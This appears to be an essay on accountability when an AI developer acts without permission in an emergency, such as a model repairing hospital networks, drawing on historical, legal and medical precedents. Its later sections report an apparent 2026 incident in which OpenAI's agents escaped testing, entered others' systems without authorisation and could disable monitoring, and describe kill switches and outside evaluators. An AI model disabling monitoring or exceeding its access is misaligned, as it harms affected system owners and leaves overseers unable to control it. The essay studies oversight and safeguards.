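| Seattle Flu Study, 2020 | Unnoticed spread of the coronavirus | Certificate, test authorisation and participants' consent | Yes, and it had refused | Tested swabs and reported a positive result | Officials learned of local spread, then stopped the tests |
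| Welchia, 2003 | Further Blaster infections | Each owner's consent | The author asked nobody | Entered and patched machines | Network outages |
| Hutchins and WannaCry, 2017 | Locked computers, including in hospitals | None | Not needed | Registered a web address | The spread of damage largely stopped |
| FBI and Exchange servers, 2021 | Hackers returning through web shells | A court warrant | Yes, and it agreed | Deleted the shells | No serious damage came to light, but flaws remained |
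| Apple and Google, 2020 | Spread of the coronavirus | None to build the system | Yes | Offered it on their own terms | A useful app in Britain, and less choice for governments |
| Starlink near Crimea, 2022 | Missile attacks, or Russian escalation | US approval, according to Musk | Yes | Declined to extend coverage | The drone attack failed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Criminals finding flaws first | None in April | Yes, and Anthropic had told it | Supplied chosen defenders | Many repairs, and unequal access |
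| Cryptography discoveries, 2026 | Exposure of encrypted data | None known for the disclosure | Yes, and the companies told it | Disclosed one result publicly and at least one privately | Faster upgrades, with the danger still unclear |

None of these cases is a clear example of the classic emergency, in which an actor needs permission and cannot get an answer in time. Chu's team got an answer and rejected it. Welchia's author never asked, and Hutchins had no need to. Executive Outcomes had a contract with a government, and the other companies could all reach the authorities. The cases therefore offer no clear precedent for a developer that wants to enter hospital computers before the ministry can reply.

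The cases still show that officials can block a useful test for weeks, that a well-meant repair can cause outages through a side effect, and that a company can shape a government's choices without breaking any law. One good example is enough to establish that each of these is possible, but not how often it happens.

If the seven private cases were a random sample, and only Welchia counted as a backfire, the 95% confidence interval for the true backfire rate would run from less than 1% to about 58%. But the sample is far from random, because people tend to remember rescues that worked and failures that caused visible disruption, such as closing an airport's check-in desks. Few remember Linux.Wifatch, a program that entered tens of thousands of home routers and similar devices from 2014, removed other malware and urged owners to change their passwords. The security company Symantec found no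 sign that it had done anything malicious. Its creators still broke into people's devices, but someone who knows only about Welchia might think such repairs always end in disaster.

The people who held back are even harder to find. Other laboratories may have had a suitable coronavirus test in February 2020 and obeyed the rules, and other researchers may have written a repairing worm and decided not to release it. Without a record of these cases, nobody can compare the results of acting with the results of waiting. Hindsight also makes the known cases harder to judge. Chu looks wise partly because her test came back positive. If the first few hundred swabs had been negative, her decision would have been just as reasonable, but hardly anyone would have heard of it.

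## What do public emergency powers teach about accountability?

Governments have suspended or broken their own rules in emergencies for more than two thousand years, and people have argued for nearly as long about how to keep officials in check when they do. Most answers assume that whoever acts holds a public post and can lose it. A company holds no such post, but many of the safeguards don't require one.

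### Who decides that there is an emergency?

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke used the word "prerogative" for a ruler's power to act for the public good without legal authority, and sometimes against the law. He argued that legislatures are too slow for some dangers and that no law can foresee everything. His example is pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire next door from spreading. Locke let the ruler act first and left the people to judge whether the act had served them. But he named no court that could settle a dispute between ruler and people, so if a ruler kept abusing the power, the people could only revolt.

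Locke also wrote that the reigns of good princes had been the most dangerous to their people's liberties, because later rulers with worse intentions cited the same acts as precedents. Similarly, if a careful developer repaired the hospitals without permission and saved 2,000 patients, a careless one could later cite the rescue to justify acting without permission.

The Roman Republic separated the power to declare an emergency from the power to deal with it. When the Senate thought a crisis needed a single commander, it asked one of the two consuls, the chief magistrates, to name a dictator, normally someone other than himself. The dictator had one task, such as fighting a particular war, and gave up the office when he finished it, or after six months at the latest. The arrangement lasted about three centuries. Sulla and Julius Caesar later took the title by force and dropped its limits.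 Sulla had no fixed term, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought that the law could never really bind whoever decides in an emergency. He opened *Political Theology* (1922) with the claim that the sovereign is the one who decides on the exception, meaning an emergency grave enough to suspend the legal order.

1. A law can only cover situations that its authors were able to describe.
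2. Nobody can describe in advance every emergency that might threaten a state, or what it would take to deal with each one.
3. So somebody has to decide, without guidance from the law, that an emergency exists and what to do about it.
4. The law cannot bind that person, who is therefore the real sovereign.

Schmitt joined the Nazi party in 1933 and in 1934 defended Hitler's murder of his opponents. That is a reason to be suspicious of his argument, but it doesn't refute it. The argument fails at its last step because a law can leave open what counts as an emergency and still specify who may declare one, who may use the special powers, how long those powers last and who reviews their use.

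Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004), in *The Law of the Exception*, describe a constitutional model of emergency powers that descends from Rome. One body declares the emergency and another uses the powers, which are temporary and meant to restore the ordinary constitution. They observe that established democracies now rely more on ordinary statutes that temporarily give the executive extra powers. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* compares constitutions on six elements of their emergency provisions and finds six typical combinations.

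Written limits on emergency powers still offer little protection if the person using the powers can dismiss whoever enforces the limits. Germany's 1919 constitution let the president rule by emergency decree and let parliament cancel the decrees. When parliament did so in July 1930, President Hindenburg dissolved it, and his government reissued the decrees.

A developer that declares an emergency and acts on its own declaration combines two roles that the Roman model separates. In the hospital case, a national cybersecurity agency could probably confirm within minutes that an attack was endangering patients, even if the ministry needed 12 hours to assess the repair. The agency's confirmation would establish that there was an emergency, but not that the developer's model was the right remedy.

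### Breaking the law openly

*Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* divides writers on emergencies into legalists, who think the response to a crisis must always be lawful, and extralegalists, who think a serious crisis calls for action outside the law. Oren Gross, a legal scholar in the second camp, proposes in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) that an official who believes only an unlawful act will avert a disaster may commit it, but must then openly admit what they did and why. The public then decides, through elections, the legislature or the courts, whether to ratify the act. If it refuses, the official faces the ordinary penalties. The rule the official broke stays in force for later cases even if the public ratifies the act.

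*Models of extra-legality* (Gross and Ní Aoláin, 2009) distinguishes Gross's model from political realism, which also accepts action outside the law. In Gross's model, the official still treats the law as binding and admits breaking it.

Gross would rather have officials break the law in an emergency and seek public ratification afterwards than write wide emergency powers into law, because he doubts that such powers stay exceptional. He calls the belief that governments can keep counterterrorism measures apart from ordinary law the "assumption of separation", and thinks it makes people too willing to tolerate extreme measures. His worry has some support in the national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979, which was still in force more than 45 years later because each president renewed it. Gross also argues that having to seek ratification after the act discourages officials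 from breaking the law, since they can't be sure the public will forgive them.

The early United States worked in much this way. During an undeclared naval war with France, Congress authorised the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. President Adams's administration told captains to seize ships coming from French ports as well. In December 1799 Captain George Little followed that order and captured the *Flying Fish*, which was leaving a French port and turned out to be Danish. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held that the president's instructions could not make the seizure lawful. Little personally owed the damages, about $8,500, and in 1807 Congress passed an act to reimburse him.

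The shipowner got his money whether or not Little deserved blame, and Congress decided separately who should ultimately bear the cost. James Pfander and Jonathan Hunt studied officials' pre-Civil War petitions to Congress for reimbursement and found that about 60% succeeded.

The main objection to Gross's model is that the public may ratify too easily, especially when it is afraid. In February 1942 President Roosevelt authorised the army to remove people from military areas. The army used this authority to remove more than 110,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them American citizens. Within weeks, after very little debate, Congress made it a crime to disobey the army's orders, and the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion in 1944. In 1988 Congress apologised and gave each survivor $20,000.

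The public may also forgive a reckless act because it happened to work. In experiments published in 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to rate decisions others had made under uncertainty, such as whether to operate on a patient. People rated the same decision as better when they learned it had turned out well.

In the hospital case, a repair with a 40% chance of success and a 20% chance of backfiring would, on average, cause more deaths than it prevents. Suppose the developer ignored warnings that these were the true odds. The repair would succeed 40% of the time, and the public would probably be grateful. It would have no effect another 40% of the time, and few people would investigate. A public that judged only by results would therefore punish the decision only 20% of the time.

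Another reason Gross's model suits a company less well is that the patients can't vote out its directors, whereas an official who admits to breaking the law can lose an election or a post. Unless prosecutors or a court take up the case, a company that openly admits to breaking the law may face only some bad publicity.

### Medicine's rules for unproven treatments

Doctors and drug regulators often have to decide whether to use an unproven product when people may die without it. In the United States, the FDA can give an emergency use authorisation to a product it has not approved. The health secretary must first declare that circumstances justify such authorisations. The FDA must then find that the threat can cause a serious or life-threatening illness, that the product may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that no adequate approved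 alternative is available. The FDA also sets conditions, such as telling patients about the risks and their right to refuse.

"May be effective" is a low standard, so the power to withdraw an authorisation is important. On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some hospital patients with Covid-19. It revoked the authorisation on 15 June, after a large trial found no benefit. A ministry with similar powers could approve the hospital repair on limited evidence and withdraw its approval as soon as repaired machines began to fail.

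The World Health Organization (WHO) developed a framework for even less certain treatments after the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014. Its 2016 guidance accepts using an unproven treatment outside a clinical trial when seven conditions are met.

- No proven treatment exists.
- Researchers cannot start a clinical trial immediately.
- There is some supporting evidence, at least from laboratory or animal studies, and a qualified scientific committee judges the balance of benefit and risk to be favourable.
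- The country's authorities and an ethics committee have approved.
- There are enough resources to keep the risks low.
- The patient gives informed consent.
- Doctors monitor the results and share them promptly.

The last condition exists partly because emergency use is a poor way to find out what works. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, doctors gave Ebola patients several unproven drugs under this framework. A randomised trial of four of them began that November. About half of the patients on two of the drugs died, compared with roughly a third on the other two.

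Rehearsals on a copy of a hospital network could provide the kind of preliminary evidence that the framework requires, and the developer could share the results. But WHO and the FDA both leave it to a public body, not the maker of a treatment, to decide whether the conditions are met. The maker supplies the evidence, and the public body may allow an unproven product to be used. When the Seattle team tested for the coronavirus without authorisation, it acted outside such a system.

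The table compares the safeguards that recur in these arrangements with what a company could provide by itself.

| Safeguard | Public example | Could a company provide it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else declares the emergency | The Roman Senate and consul; the US health secretary | No |
| Limited purpose | The dictator's single task | Partly. It can publish the purpose, but it would also interpret it. |
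| Limited time | Six months in Rome | Partly. It can set an expiry time, but it could also extend it. |
| Consent | WHO's rule on patients | Partly. It can ask most hospitals, but hardly every patient. |
| Openness | Gross's public admission; WHO's shared results | Yes, though outsiders would have to trust its account. |
| An outside power to stop | The FDA's power to revoke | Only by giving real control to someone it cannot dismiss |
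| Consequences afterwards | Captain Little's damages | Partly. It can insure itself and promise to pay, but it cannot credibly judge itself. |

### From notice to penalty

*The Preventive Use of Force* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2004) combines many of these safeguards in one scheme for states that want to attack before a threat is imminent. Such a state would first present its evidence to the UN Security Council and agree to let an impartial body examine the war afterwards. It would face penalties if that body found its case unfounded, and countries that had opposed a justified action would have to answer for their opposition. If the Council failed to act, the state could turn to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

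No government has adopted the scheme, but it would discourage states from exaggerating their evidence, because investigators would later compare their claims with what they find. A version for private developers would start with notice and end, if necessary, with a penalty.

The developer should notify the ministry and the hospitals before the model enters the first machine, or at that moment if the delay from even a short call would lead to deaths. The notice should say what the model will do, where, why waiting would be worse, how likely it is to succeed or backfire, and how to stop it. Most current reporting duties start too late for this. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours of a safety incident. The paper also cites a principle in the EU's code of practice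 that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Without a similar assurance, the developer's lawyers might advise it to say nothing.

A developer can get public authorisation in an emergency only if someone is available to answer its call. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, recommend a government hotline whose staff know how to recognise an AI emergency, along with regular drills. If developers took part in the drills, they and the government would learn how long an answer takes, and those developers could hardly claim that they didn't know whom to call.

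The developer must also preserve a record, which should include the estimates, failed rehearsals, instructions to the model, warnings from staff and a log of every change the model made. Such evidence can easily disappear. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages through an internal service, which crashed. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the company wiped the message board when it rebuilt the service. California's complaint says OpenAI reported in October that internal agents were able to disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The log should therefore go continuously to an outside body, where neither the model nor the company can alter it.

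The developer can claim to act alone only because the ministry has not answered, so that claim should end when the ministry replies, or after 12 hours without a reply. Only the ministry or a court should be able to extend this limit. The passwords and keys that let the model into the hospitals' systems should expire at the same time, because a written deadline alone is easy to miss during an attack.

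The ministry and each hospital also need a way to stop the model without going through the company. Chatham House distinguishes circuit breakers, which trip automatically under set conditions, from kill switches, which shut a system down or pause it. A circuit breaker could halt the repair everywhere if one repaired machine failed to restart, and a hospital could use a kill switch to exclude its own network. Both need testing, since stopping the model halfway through an update might leave a ventilator unable to run. The safest design would finish or reverse the current change before stopping.

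After the emergency, a body that the company did not choose should review what happened. It needs the power to demand documents and question staff, and its members should include people who understand hospital equipment and someone who speaks for patients. It also needs time and its own experts. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days in OpenAI's offices and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One researcher later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

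Reviewers should judge the decision on what the developer knew, or could have found out, when it acted. To limit hindsight bias, they could assess the estimates and rehearsals before studying the outcome, although they would probably have heard about a famous rescue or disaster. Employees must also be able to raise concerns safely. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) notes that SB 53's special protection for whistleblowers covers only staff whose job involves catastrophic risks. An engineer on the hospital project who had doubts about the repair might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law protects anyone who reports a legal violation.

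Compensation should not wait for a verdict on blame, since the victims' loss does not depend on it. If courts awarded $5 million for each of 5,000 deaths, the total would be $25 billion, more than many developers could pay. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power, and since 1957 it has required operators to carry insurance or other financial protection. A 2005 law instead shields makers of emergency medicines from most lawsuits and sends injured people to a government fund, which has paid only a small share of Covid-19 claims. Shielding AI developers in the same way would be fair only if a fund reliably paid their victims.

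If the developer had to bear the whole cost, it would pay for 500 deaths on average but receive nothing for the 1,200 patients it expected to save, so a company that considered only its finances would never attempt the repair. Congress's treatment of Captain Little suggests a solution. The developer or its insurer would pay the victims immediately, and the government would reimburse whichever had paid if the reviewers found that the developer had good grounds and took proper care.

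If the developer had poor grounds for acting, it should get no reimbursement and should pay a penalty, even if the repair succeeded. Penalising only failed repairs would let a reckless developer escape punishment through luck. Lying in the notice or destroying the record should bring the heaviest penalties, because the review relies on an honest notice and an intact record. As in Buchanan and Keohane's scheme, the ministry should have to explain itself if it ignored a well-founded request while patients died.

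### Permission in advance or forgiveness afterwards

Before an attack, a legislature could give developers standing permission to repair the systems of hospitals that had signed up, effective once a public agency declared an emergency. It could require an independent test of the model, proof of insurance and a working stop switch. Hospitals would have consented in advance, and engineers would know whether their work was legal.

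A standing permission takes time to prepare. Winter and Bullock argue that governments need years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and write flexible rules, and so should start before the danger is obvious. But they deliberately leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals, calling them a double-edged sword and citing the government's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. A standing permission carries less of that danger, because it would let companies help without letting officials force them to. A legislature might still draft the conditions too loosely, or a company might stretch them to cover an attack that nobody had in mind.

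Forgiveness works better for unexpected emergencies because it doesn't require anyone to foresee them. But it gives companies that are popular, rich or on good terms with the government more reason to act than equally capable companies, because they can expect to be forgiven. Relying on forgiveness also worsens the unilateralist's curse, since the developer most optimistic about both its model and its chances of forgiveness will tend to act first.

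After the attacks of September 2001, US telephone companies helped the NSA intercept communications without court warrants, and customers sued. In 2008 Congress gave the companies retroactive immunity if the attorney general certified certain facts, for example that they had received written assurances that the programme was lawful and authorised by the president. Courts then dismissed dozens of lawsuits without deciding whether the companies had broken the law. The companies never had to give the public account that Gross's model requires. Unlike a developer acting alone, however, they had at least acted at the government's request.

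A legislature could grant permission for emergencies it can foresee and reserve forgiveness for the rest. A developer that could have applied for permission and chose not to should have a much weaker claim to forgiveness than one facing a danger that nobody had foreseen.

### What existing checks can do

OpenAI and Anthropic both have internal bodies meant to put safety before profit. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the company, and it can halt the release of a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally asked for a delay and met no resistance. But in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, everyone on the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The group found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff.

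The group also describes a gap that would matter in the hospital case. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers models the company uses internally, but the narrower framework it published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and EU rules mostly covers models it releases. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the narrower framework, so a repair by an unreleased model might fall outside the promises the state can most easily enforce.

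Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects directors to the company's board. It could replace directors who had approved a reckless repair. But neither the trust nor OpenAI's committee represents the hospitals, and neither can make its company compensate them.

Outside evaluators are more independent but have less power. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI promised them "deep access" and linked the work to its commitments under the White House Accord. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training,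 mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests and, in 2027, how the company uses the results to decide on a release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

Apollo's terms are the clearest. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that a team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

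Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, argues that assessors are not independent if the company controls much of what they investigate.

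That criticism is fair, but it would be wrong to dismiss the evaluators as paid spokespeople. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though it accepts access and computing credits from developers, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. An earlier case shows both the limits and the value of such arrangements. METR (2025) disclosed that OpenAI had reviewed one of its reports before publication and that METR had removed a reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request. METR said that its conclusions were the same.

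*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks that would hold up even if someone tried to deceive the auditors. It says that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack features that are standard in more established industries. Evaluators at the highest level could provide much of the evidence for reviewing an emergency deployment, but they couldn't compensate victims, impose a penalty or order the developer to stop.

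A court can do those things. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on the day the company announced the agreements. A coalition of state attorneys general had already demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, protect staff who reported harm and stop the testing until it could show that it was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping while it assured the public that its tests were strictly controlled, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

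IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the suit's two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public and letting agents enter other people's systems without authorisation. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance because the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe tests. A developer that had repaired hospitals could answer the second claim better than OpenAI can by pointing to the patients it was trying to save. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

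Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) explains that if California wins, a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents and secure its testing environments. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation. These remedies would be poorly suited to a hospital repair that backfired. A developer that had worked for free would have no direct profits to give up, and even if a court counted each of 5,000 deaths as a violation, the penalties would total $12.5 million. The families could sue for far more, but they would have to prove fault in most cases, and a court might take years to decide.
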